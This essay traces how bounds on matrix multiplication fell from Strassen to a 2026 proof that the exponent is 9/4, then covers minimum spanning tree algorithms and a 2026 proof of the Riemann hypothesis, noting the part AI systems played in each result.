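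Dumas and colleagues used a change of coordinates. To multiply A by B, choose three invertible matrices U, V and W, and apply the scheme to UAV⁻¹ and VBW⁻¹. The V⁻¹ and V cancel, so the result is U(AB)W⁻¹, and multiplying by U⁻¹ on the left and W on the right recovers AB. Building these steps into the scheme changes every coefficient but not the number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a U, V and W that leave only fractions as coefficients, and the new scheme works for any kind of number that can be divided by 2. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's 3×4×7 scheme.

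They had relied on the scheme's symmetries and some good guesses. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, replaced the guesswork with a procedure that either finds suitable matrices or proves that none exist. The procedure shows that no change of coordinates makes the coefficients of Kaporin's scheme real. AlphaEvolve's scheme does have a version with fractional coefficients, so the two schemes must be essentially different. AlphaEvolve's was the first 48-multiplication scheme that turned out to work without complex numbers, which is a smaller achievement than the one in the abstract but more useful.

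In March 2026 Dumas and colleagues used the remaining freedom in U, V and W to reduce rounding errors (*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*). By one measure, the worst-case error grows like n^2.335, down from n^2.628 in their June 2025 version. By the more traditional measure, Strassen's formulas still have a slightly better bound, but in tests on random matrices the new version was almost always more accurate.

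The number of additions has also fallen. AlphaEvolve's scheme needed more than a thousand when first published, but by September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had presented a version with 204 operations besides the 48 multiplications. Two rounds of Strassen's original formulas take 49 multiplications and 198 additions. The new scheme therefore saves one block multiplication in exchange for six quicker operations. This is worthwhile for large matrices, but it saves at most about 2% each time the scheme is applied.

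### Three by three

Neither AlphaEvolve nor anyone else has found a scheme for 3-by-3 matrices that uses fewer multiplications than Laderman's 23. A scheme would need at most 21 to beat Strassen's exponent, because 22 would give a slightly higher one.

Many schemes multiply 3-by-3 matrices with 23 multiplications, whereas Strassen's is essentially the only one that multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven. In 2021 Marijn Heule, Kauers and Martina Seidl published 17,376 essentially different 3-by-3 schemes, found with software for solving logic puzzles. Perminov's *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) brought the total to at least 78,634 that November. Some researchers have settled for reducing the number of additions instead. Laderman's scheme took 98. *A Rank 23 Algorithm for Multiplying 3 x 3 Matrices* (2026), by a team that included Joshua Stapleton, gave a scheme with 59, and others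 had reached 55 by July.

All those searches suggested that 22 multiplications might be impossible, but for a long time nobody could prove a lower bound close to 23. Bläser's bound of 19 dates from 2003. Then in 2026 the bound for arithmetic modulo 2 rose to 20, 21, 22 and finally 23. Rudich and Rousseau proved the bound of 22 in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026), for which agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the search code and the Lean proofs. In October, Tomar proved the bound of 23, which rules out 22 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026).

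Tomar's proof assumes that a scheme with 22 multiplications exists and considers its 22 left-hand factors. Modulo 2, there are only 511 possible factors. The proof limits how they can combine by restricting the first matrix so that some of them are always zero. The products that contain those factors drop out, and the remaining products must still solve the restricted problem. If that problem needs at least 20 multiplications, at most two products can have dropped out. The argument that six multiplications are too few for 2-by-2 matrices starts the same way. Together, many such limits leave 75,327,600 sets of left-hand factors, counting sets that are equivalent by symmetry only once. For each set, a computer check showed that no right-hand factors complete the scheme.

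AI tools did much of the work, including the proof plan, the programs and the two Lean versions. In the stricter version, Lean's small trusted core evaluates every step, which took about 530,000 hours of processor time.

Any scheme with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, so it can't have fewer than 23 multiplications either. This argument doesn't cover schemes with halves or complex numbers among their coefficients. As of late November 2026, Perminov puts the minimum for these between 21 and 23, and credits the lower bound to a proof that Andrey Ivanov posted in October. AlphaEvolve's 4-by-4 scheme has halves in it, and Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates removes them, so a better 3-by-3 scheme with fractions could still exist.

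### Insight, computing power or effort

Once Brent had written down his equations in 1970, anyone with a computer could have searched for better schemes and checked the results. This raises the question of why a better scheme for 4-by-4 matrices wasn't found until 2022.

Computing power explains less of the delay for the modulo 2 result than one might expect. AlphaTensor needed modern hardware to train its network, but a search by flips doesn't. A 4-by-4 scheme modulo 2 fits into 300 bytes, and a flip changes a few dozen of its bits. A 1990s workstation could probably have made billions of flips a day, which may well have been enough to find a scheme with 47 multiplications. The idea of a flip requires only school algebra. If so, a slightly more inventive researcher could have avoided much of the delay since the 1990s.

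It is less clear that anyone lacked the ability. In the comments under Fortnow's post, a reader asked why going from 98 to 96 was a breakthrough but going from 96 to 95 was a small improvement, when both came from clever computer searches. Fortnow asked in reply whether Kauers and Moosbauer would even have tried if AlphaTensor hadn't shown that improvements were possible. They probably would have tried something, since Kauers had been searching for matrix schemes for years. But how quickly they found their improvement suggests that knowing improvements were possible helped a great deal, much as Kolmogorov's conjecture gave Karatsuba a reason to look.

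Earlier searchers also spent much of their effort on 3-by-3 matrices, the smallest unsettled case, and naturally tried whole-number coefficients first. Tomar's proof means that none of those whole-number searches could have found a method with 22 multiplications. Years of failure there may have made larger formats look hopeless too.

For the 48-multiplication scheme, computing power probably mattered more. The search has to adjust 2,304 complex numbers at once, from many starting points, and Novikov and colleagues allowed up to about 100 hours of computing to test a single program. Kaporin succeeded without a language model, so one wasn't necessary. But using one did make the work much less laborious, because a single general-purpose system improved 14 formats that specialists had spent years on. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve got better results with better language models,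 whereas its predecessor FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. This is some evidence that intelligence helps with this kind of search, at least the kind of intelligence needed to suggest sensible changes to a program.

The reward was also small. After 1979 a better 4-by-4 scheme couldn't improve the best exponent, and in practice it would save at most 2% over a method that few programs used, so hardly anyone had a strong reason to spend a year looking for one. Improving the lower bound for 3-by-3 matrices also offered little reward and had no practical use. That bound stayed at 19 for 23 years, until AI agents could write the search programs and the proofs.

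## The exponent of matrix multiplication, from 1969 to its exact value in 2026

The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, or ω (omega), limits how much schemes for small matrices can save on large ones. It describes how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. Formally, ω is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the numbers τ for which some method needs at most a constant times n^τ operations.

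The ordinary method shows that ω is at most 3, and Strassen's formulas lower that bound to 2.807. ω can't be less than 2, because any program has to produce n² entries. Many specialists were sure that ω was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" in that value over the decades, though he saw no strong argument either way. In the autumn of 2026, an AI model at OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

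If a scheme multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications, the divide-and-conquer rule gives the exponent log_v r. The number of additions doesn't affect the exponent. "The additions sort of disappear," as computer scientist Chris Umans put it in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021).

### From 2.807 to 2.375 in 21 years

The table below gives a selection of the successive upper bounds on ω that Zadeh (2026) lists in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*. The August 2026 bound is from Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

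| Year | Found by | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
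| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.37115924 |

The bound fell by 0.432 between 1969 and 1990, and by 0.0043 over the next 36 years. Most of the early progress came from three ideas.

Bini and colleagues used approximate schemes, which contain a small number ε and whose answers need only approach the right ones as ε shrinks. Their scheme multiplies a 3-by-2 matrix by a 2-by-2 one with 10 multiplications instead of 12, which gives the exponent 2.7799. In 1980 Bini showed how to make such a scheme exact. Its result is the right answer plus multiples of ε, ε² and so on, so fitting a polynomial through the results for several values of ε gives the exact answer as the constant term. The number of extra runs grows so slowly with the size of the matrices that the exponent stays the same.

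Schönhage did several unrelated calculations at once. Suppose someone wants all 16 products of the numbers a₁ to a₄ with the numbers b₁ to b₄, and also the sum u₁v₁ + … + u₉v₉. Done separately, this takes 25 multiplications. Schönhage needed 17. He first adds small multiples εu to the a's and εv to the b's, so each of the 16 products comes out close to the right value, and the products uv are present in the answers, multiplied by ε². Adding up all 16 answers, subtracting the single product (a₁ + … + a₄)(b₁ + … + b₄) and dividing by ε² leaves the sum of nine products. (He arranges the u's and v's in a four-by-four grid, with a few extra entries that make the terms in ε cancel.)

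Both calculations are matrix products, a column times a row and a row times a column. Schönhage proved that if r multiplications are enough for several independent matrix products, then the numbers of multiplications those products ordinarily take, each raised to the power ω/3, add up to at most r. Here 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, so ω is below 2.55. A more refined version lowered the bound to 2.522.

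Strassen's laser method of 1986 starts from a calculation that isn't itself a matrix multiplication but takes few operations for what it contains. The table of products it has to compute splits into blocks, each of which is a small matrix multiplication. These blocks share inputs and outputs, so the method combines the calculation with itself many times, which produces a vast number of blocks, and then sets chosen inputs to zero until the remaining blocks have nothing in common. Schönhage's inequality turns those independent products into an upper bound on ω. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a better starting calculation, and chose which blocks to keep using sets of whole numbers in which no three members are evenly spaced.

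### The laser method after 1990

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, note that every new bound since 1986 has come from the laser method. For twenty years nobody improved on Coppersmith and Winograd's bound. Then Andrew Stothers extended their analysis to a higher power of the same starting calculation, which lowered the bound by 0.0018. Davie and Stothers (2013), in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*, call this "a small improvement".

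By the 2020s the work was largely numerical optimisation, with a program calculating how much of each kind of block to keep. Dupont and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, went one level deeper than their predecessors and so increased the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Their own optimisation program produced about 60% of the 0.000162 reduction in the exponent. The rest came after they used AlphaEvolve, the system that had improved the schemes for small matrices, to rewrite the optimiser. Zadeh then used symmetries to reduce the number of parameters to 212,820 and lowered the exponent by another 0.000018. If the hidden constants were equal, all the improvements since 1990 would together save about 6% of the operations on matrices with a million rows.

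Specialists knew that the method was nearly exhausted. In 2014 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved limits on it in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, analysing ever higher powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation can't prove a bound below 2.3725, and broad generalisations of the method can't get below about 2.3078. The bounds since 2023 are slightly lower than 2.3725 because they use a refined analysis that keeps combinations of blocks the earlier one threw away. But even 2.3078 is well above the true value. The blog post *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) discusses a paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams that extended such limits to a much wider class of methods. None of those methods can reach 2 from a starting calculation like Coppersmith and Winograd's.

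So by 2018 at the latest, anyone hoping for a large improvement had good reason to look for a different starting calculation.

### An upper bound of 9/4

OpenAI's model started from the multiplication of polynomials. A manuscript dated 24 September 2026 gave a bound just below 2.258, and one dated 2 October gave 9/4. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released the proof of 9/4 on 6 October, which is also the date on Zadeh's paper. The 9/4 bound was 0.121 lower than Zadeh's, a difference about 28 times the total improvement from the laser method since 1990.

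The core of the proof is a way to fit three calculations into one. Take the short polynomial 2 + 3z, and suppose one wants its products with 5 and with 6, and also the number 2×1 + 3×4. The ordinary way takes six multiplications. Instead, put all the other numbers into one long polynomial, with the 4 and the 1 in the middle and scaled down by ε = 0.001:

(2 + 3z)(5 + 0.004z + 0.001z² + 6z³) = 10 + 15.008z + 0.014z² + 12.003z³ + 18z⁴.

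The two coefficients on the left are 10 and 15 and the two on the right are 12 and 18, apart from errors that vanish with ε. The 5 and the 6 are too far from the middle to affect the coefficient of z², so dividing that coefficient by ε gives exactly 14. Toom's method finds all five coefficients with only five multiplications, by fitting the polynomial through five points. Schönhage had also hidden a second calculation in the small terms of the first, but here the second calculation goes into a gap where no other terms interfere.

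The same trick works for longer polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial A by one suitable long polynomial gives two complete products and one "middle product", which consists of the middle coefficients of a third product. A middle product is as useful as a complete one, because it is the same calculation with an input and the output exchanged.

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives a short route from this trick to 9/4. It assigns each polynomial multiplication a *value*, roughly the number of elementary products in the matrix multiplications that one can extract from it. With r multiplications, one can multiply matrices with about r^(1/ω) rows. Their product involves r^(3/ω) elementary products, so a calculation that takes r multiplications can have a value of at most r^(3/ω).

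Now let A have p coefficients and let the other polynomial have q. Lengthening the other polynomial to 3q + p − 1 coefficients at least triples the value, since the longer multiplication does three of the shorter ones. The 2q + p − 1 extra coefficients therefore add at least twice the original value. By another lemma, each further coefficient adds no more than the one before, so the first adds at least the average, which is at least a fraction 2/(2q + p − 1) of the original value, or about 2/(3p) when p and q are equal. By symmetry, the same bound holds for adding one coefficient to A. Increasing both lengths by one therefore raises the value by a fraction of at least about 4/(3p), which is the rate at which p^(4/3) grows.

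Multiplying two polynomials of length p takes 2p − 1 multiplications. Therefore

p^(4/3) ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω),

which can only hold for large p if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω. That means ω ≤ 9/4. If the value had grown like p^(3/2), the same argument would have given ω = 2.

The remaining difficulty is that the three calculations all use the same polynomial A, while Schönhage's inequality needs independent calculations. OpenAI's model found a way to separate them with almost no asymptotic loss. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) call this separation principle a central ingredient of the proof.

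The original argument takes 13 pages and doesn't produce an algorithm. It gives "no competitive finite matrix size", according to the manuscript as quoted in *What the Machine Invented* (2026). It uses Strassen's *asymptotic spectrum*, a theory from the 1980s that compares calculations through numerical measures like the value above. OpenAI's Lean version covers the complex numbers. On 22 October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound to every field, meaning any number system that allows division by everything except zero. Five days later, Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

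### Building the algorithm

Pass (2026) built an algorithm from elementary steps in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, published on 30 October. The result is an identity like Strassen's for matrices of some fixed size.

1. **Packing.** Pass uses c polynomial multiplications to do c + 2, where c is any whole number from 2 up. To multiply A by the polynomials P₁ to P_(c+1), one multiplies it by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, each of which is only one coefficient longer than the originals. Shifting each result one place further than the last and adding them all up makes nearly everything cancel. Only AP₁ at the bottom and AP_(c+1) at the top survive, and the other products follow by subtraction. The gap between them has room for a middle product scaled by ε, as in the numerical example.
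2. **Compounding.** The gain from one packing is small, so Pass uses polynomials in 2d variables and applies the packing in each of them. In half of the variables he uses its mirror image, in which complete and middle products change places. With two variables and c = 4, 16 multiplications give 36 results. Of these, 26 have the same mixture of complete and middle parts as the multiplications they came from, and only those are useful for the next steps. In general, at least one result in d + 1 is usable.
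3. **Separating.** All the results so far share the same left-hand polynomial. To allow a different one for each, Pass combines them into a single new polynomial that takes the value A₁ at 1, A₂ at 2 and so on, and runs the packing at enough points to recover each answer. This less than doubles the cost.
4. **Covering all dimensions.** The gain up to this point only reduces the number of columns in the matrices. Two more copies of the construction, with the roles of the inputs and the output exchanged, reduce the number of rows and the length that the two matrices have in common.
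5. **Repeating.** Each round leaves smaller matrices and longer polynomials. After enough rounds, one multiplies the polynomials by fitting them through points and removes ε by Bini's method.

The exponent comes from the balance between the gain and the cost. When c is large, the packing yields more results by a factor of about 1 + 2/c, and its polynomials are longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. A full round divides the number of rows by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and makes the polynomial work about (1 + 3/c)^(6d) times as expensive. The exponent is the logarithm of the cost divided by the logarithm of the size, which approaches (6 × 3)/(4 × 2) = 9/4. For smaller c, with d as large as necessary, Pass's formula gives the following limits:

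| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

Even c = 10 beats every bound from the laser method.

Pass used AI heavily, though he describes the main ideas behind the constructions as his own. OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped him learn about the problem and explore constructions. When he asked it to prove the separation step with ideas from error-correcting codes, it proposed the way of encoding the right-hand polynomials. Another AI system, Aristotle, wrote a Lean proof of the result in a single run. The proof has about 3,600 lines, compared with about 20,700 for OpenAI's.

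### Why nothing can beat 9/4

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients, under the usual rules for combining them, can give a bound below 9/4. Like the earlier limits on the laser method, this left open whether a different starting calculation could do better. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method has an exponent below 9/4.

Until then, lower bounds had barely improved. The best ones, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², only showed that the number of multiplications is at least a constant times n², and the constant doesn't affect the exponent. Aaronson wrote that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

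Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. It assumes that some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin, then considers a seemingly unrelated task, testing whether the words in a list are all different. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours is one way to do this. The proof uses networks that perform this test with small components, each connected to at most three bits. A separate theorem shows that the size of these networks per bit must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the word length. But a faster matrix multiplication would let one compress the networks repeatedly until they were smaller than the theorem allows, so no such method exists.

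The compression argument is geometric and assigns each calculation a measure of computational work that behaves like a distance. Matrix multiplication's three indices (row, column and the one summed over) form a triangle. The critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4.

In the Lean version, a program is a fixed list of steps. Each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two numbers, which may be constants, inputs or earlier results, and counts as one operation. The outputs must exactly equal the entries of the matrix product for every input. The theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field in this model. It doesn't cover programs that work on the individual digits of the numbers.

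The manuscript goes further than the Lean proof by allowing division and by giving a bound for each matrix size as well as for the exponent. By its bound, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Excluding division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help over infinite fields.

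In early December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported an independent rebuild of the 257,771-line Lean proof. Two separate checking programs accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean version also proves from scratch the theorem about lists, which the manuscript takes from companion papers.

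### What changes in practice

Programs that multiply matrices will keep using the ordinary method, or a few rounds of Strassen's. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. With the parameters in his proof, the smallest identity that beats even Strassen's exponent is for matrices with more than 10^200 rows, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

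The lower bound also doesn't rule out much faster methods for matrices of practical size. With 1,000 rows, it requires only about 2.8 million multiplications, while the ordinary method uses a billion. Below 625 rows, the new bound is weaker than Bläser's.

The effect on theory is larger. Computer scientists state the running times of many algorithms for networks and equations in terms of ω, and can now replace it with a number, though some of those problems may have faster solutions that avoid matrix multiplication. Amanov and colleagues also show that one can multiply an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n one in little more than n² steps, about the time it takes to write down the answer. The laser method could do this only when the short side was at most about n^0.32.

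Decades of work on the exponent stalled near 2.37. The limits that Ambainis and colleagues proved for the laser method explain this better than Maier's suggestion that the work stalled because the true value is above 2. That suggestion doesn't seem right, since the bound was still 0.12 above the true value.

### An upper bound that was possible in 1980

The upper bound is a thinking-limited discovery, and its ingredients are fairly easy to date.

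| Ingredient | Available from | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying polynomials by fitting them through points | 1963 | OpenAI and Pass |
| Running a small scheme on blocks | 1969 | OpenAI and Pass |
| Exchanging the roles of inputs and output | 1973 | OpenAI and Pass |
| Approximate schemes and a way to make them exact | 1980 | OpenAI and Pass |
| Strassen's asymptotic spectrum | 1988 | OpenAI |
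| Using Fourier transforms to separate products | 2003 | OpenAI |

*What the Machine Invented* traces the last ingredient to Henry Cohn and Umans, who in 2003 proposed a way to multiply matrices using symmetry groups. If OpenAI's proof were the only one, the earliest feasible date would be 2003. Pass's version doesn't need the last two ingredients, so the earliest feasible date is 1980 and the discovery lag is 46 years. However, Pass already knew the answer and the trick, and the elementary proof would have been much harder to find without them.

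The exponent of matrix multiplication was a famous problem that many people worked on, and around 1980 they were improving the bound almost every year. A jump from 2.5 to 2.25 would have fitted that period well. Even a crude version of the argument, with c = 10, would have held the record until 2026. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone had the packing trick and failed to follow it up, so probably nobody thought of it.

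Part of the reason may be that the laser method gave researchers a fairly safe way to set a record, by analysing the same calculation in more detail, whereas years spent on a new starting calculation might have produced nothing. Still, the field also had a serious alternative in Cohn and Umans's approach, which had its own literature. Several of the people who improved the laser method also proved its limits, so they knew they needed something else, but they didn't find it. This suggests a shortage of ideas as well as a poor choice of where to look.

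Raw ability explains only part of this, however, because an AI system can also try far more starting points than a small group of specialists can.

OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts failed before this one worked. An equally able group of mathematicians, patient enough to test fifty starting calculations, might also have found polynomials. But a sharper mathematician in the 1980s who knew Toom's, Bini's and Schönhage's work could well have noticed the gap in the middle of the product, and much of the 46-year delay therefore looks avoidable.

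The lower bound, by contrast, was probably delayed by the difficulty of the mathematics. The question had been open since 1969, and proving even ω > 2 would have made anyone's career, yet nobody had a promising approach. Most of the 111 pages are devoted to new machinery, so there is no obvious list of earlier ingredients whose dates would show when the proof became possible. A widespread belief that ω = 2 may have discouraged some people from trying, but Aaronson didn't share that belief and still thought such a proof was far out of reach.

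## Minimum spanning trees and the Riemann hypothesis, both settled with AI in November 2026

In the week before OpenAI released its proof that no method of multiplying matrices has an exponent below 9/4, people working with AI solved two older problems. One was how quickly a computer can find the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Specialists had long known exactly what they were looking for in both cases, whereas Karatsuba's discovery was delayed mostly because people had not asked the question.

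### Connecting five towns

Suppose a power company wants to connect five towns, A to E, and has seven lines to choose from:

| Line | B–C | A–C | A–B | D–E | B–D | C–D | C–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Power can reach a town through other towns, so four lines are enough, and a line that closes a loop wastes money. A set of lines that connects every town without a loop is a *spanning tree*, and the cheapest one is the *minimum spanning tree*. The cheapest of the 21 spanning trees here uses B–C, A–C, D–E and B–D and costs 16. With 50 towns and a possible line between every two of them, there are more than 10^81 spanning trees, too many to check one by one.

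However you divide the towns into two groups, the cheapest line between the groups belongs to the minimum spanning tree, provided no two lines cost the same. If a tree left that line out, adding it would close a loop, and the loop would have to cross between the groups somewhere else, on a more expensive line. Removing the more expensive line would give a cheaper tree.

The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published the first method in 1926, after hearing about the problem from a power company in Moravia. The method starts by selecting the cheapest line from each town. In the example, this is A–C for A, B–C for both B and C, and D–E for both D and E, which leaves the groups ABC and DE. It then selects the cheapest line out of each group, which is B–D for both, and the network is complete. Every round at least halves the number of groups, so n towns need at most log₂ n rounds. Each round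 involves checking each of the m lines once, so the total running time is on the order of m log n.

The rule only requires comparing prices, so somebody could have found it centuries earlier. But few people had large networks to plan before the telegraph and the power grid, and a planner can find the answer for five towns by eye.

Borůvka wrote in Czech, in the journal of a Moravian natural science society. Vojtěch Jarník, also Czech, read the paper and in 1930 published a simpler method, which starts from one town and keeps adding the cheapest line that reaches a new one. People usually call it Prim's algorithm, as *Linear Time Algorithms Based on Multilevel Prefix Tree for Finding Shortest Path* (2007) points out, because Robert Prim at Bell Labs rediscovered it in 1957. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did so too in 1959. Joseph Kruskal's method of 1956 goes through the lines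 from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. Kruskal had seen a summary of Borůvka's work but thought the method needlessly elaborate, though the fastest algorithms were later based on it.

Jarník's method went unrecognized outside Czechoslovakia for about 27 years. A translator could have shortened the delay, but it did little harm, since Prim and Dijkstra each found the method without apparent difficulty once they had a use for it.

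### From m log n to almost m

Any method has to look at every line, because one it skipped might be the cheapest. The running time therefore can't grow more slowly than m. The remaining question was whether it could grow only in proportion to m, which computer scientists call *linear time*. The last column of this table shows the extra factor for a million towns and two million lines, ignoring hidden constants.

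| Year | Found by | Cost | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Borůvka | m log n | 20 |
| 1975 | Yao | m log log n | 4.3 |
| mid-1980s | Fredman and Tarjan | m β(m, n) | 4 |
| 1995 | Karger, Klein and Tarjan | m on average, using random choices | none |
| 2000 | Chazelle | m α(m, n) | at most 4 |
| 2026 | Khanna, Putterman and Song | m | none |

β is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get below m/n. α, the inverse of the Ackermann function, grows even more slowly and never exceeds 4 for a network that could physically exist. For practical purposes the problem was finished by the 1980s. Theorists kept working on it because it is one of the most basic problems about networks and they didn't know the exact answer.

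The randomised method of 1995 achieves linear time by throwing away most of the lines early:

1. Run two rounds of Borůvka's method, which leaves at most a quarter as many groups as there were towns.
2. Toss a coin for each remaining line. Use the whole method again to find the cheapest network among the lines that came up heads.
3. Discard every line that would be the dearest on the loop it closes with that network. Such a line can't be part of the answer.
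4. Use the whole method again on the lines that are left.

A short argument about coin tosses explains why the third step works so well. Go through the lines from cheapest to most expensive. A line can survive only if, when its turn comes, it would join two parts of the sampled network that are still separate. It then joins them if its coin comes up heads. With g groups there can be at most g − 1 joins, and since half the tosses come up heads, at most about 2g lines survive on average. The two smaller problems together therefore contain, on average, at most half of the original lines plus one line for every two towns. The work shrinks fast enough from round to round that the total stays within a fixed multiple of m.

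An unlucky series of tosses can slow the method down, but this is extremely unlikely. The open question was whether a *deterministic* method, one that makes no random choices, could always finish in linear time. Bernard Chazelle came very close in 2000 with a queue that quickly returns the cheapest lines but overstates the prices of a small, controlled share of the lines, so his method then has to repair the resulting mistakes.

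There were good reasons to think linear time was possible. The randomised method already achieved it on average. Deterministic methods could also check in linear time whether a given tree was the cheapest, according to *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs*. In 1994 Michael Fredman and Dan Willard published a deterministic linear-time method for finding the tree, but it works on the binary digits of the prices. Most other methods only compare prices, two at a time, and no one knew whether a deterministic method of that kind could run in linear time.

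### An algorithm that was already fast enough

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic method that is as fast as any comparison-based method can be, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast that was. Their method breaks the network into pieces so small that the computer has time to search through every possible strategy for such a piece and pick the best one. It then uses those strategies on all the pieces. Using the best strategies guarantees the method's speed relative to other comparison-based methods, but it doesn't show how many comparisons those strategies need.

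On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Fredman and Willard had already dealt with methods that use the digits of the edge weights, so the new algorithm presumably works by comparing weights. If so, Pettie and Ramachandran's 2002 method already ran in linear time, but nobody proved it for 24 years. Anyone who programmed that method in 2002 would have had an algorithm with the best possible growth rate, though it would have been much slower in practice than Kruskal's.

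Khanna and his co-authors credit OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson wrote about the result the day after it came out, and *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cited it before the end of the month.

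Borůvka's rounds, linear-time checking and Chazelle's error-prone queue were all available by 2000. The discovery lag is 26 years if the new proof needs nothing more recent, and shorter if it uses a later theorem. The lag can't be much longer than fifty years however it is measured, because the question dates only from the 1970s.

### What Riemann conjectured

There are 25 prime numbers below 100 and 78,498 below a million. They get rarer in a fairly regular way. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 too many.

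The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in this estimate. One way to state it is that, for every x above 2,657, the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π). When x is one million, the limit is about 550. Computers had confirmed the limit for very large numbers, but checking individual cases could not show that it holds for every x above 2,657.

Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function,

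ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum runs over all whole numbers, but Leonhard Euler had shown that it equals a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains why the two are equal. The factor for 2 covers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the factor for 3 covers 1, 3, 9 and so on, and multiplying all the factors gives every whole number exactly once. The zeta function therefore contains information about the primes.

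Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and looked at where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof.

The two versions agree because each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, much as a Fourier transform builds a signal out of waves. If the zero has real part σ, its wave grows roughly like x^σ. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. The waves are therefore smallest when every zero has real part exactly 1/2.

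Before 2026, mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. As late as 2024, Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* reported that mathematicians had "no idea how to prove" the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of all the zeros are below 1 by at least some fixed amount. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the argument. The full hypothesis was settled a month later.

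### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes him as a serious number theorist and junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper, because a written version had come to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it inappropriate to post something nobody could read. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

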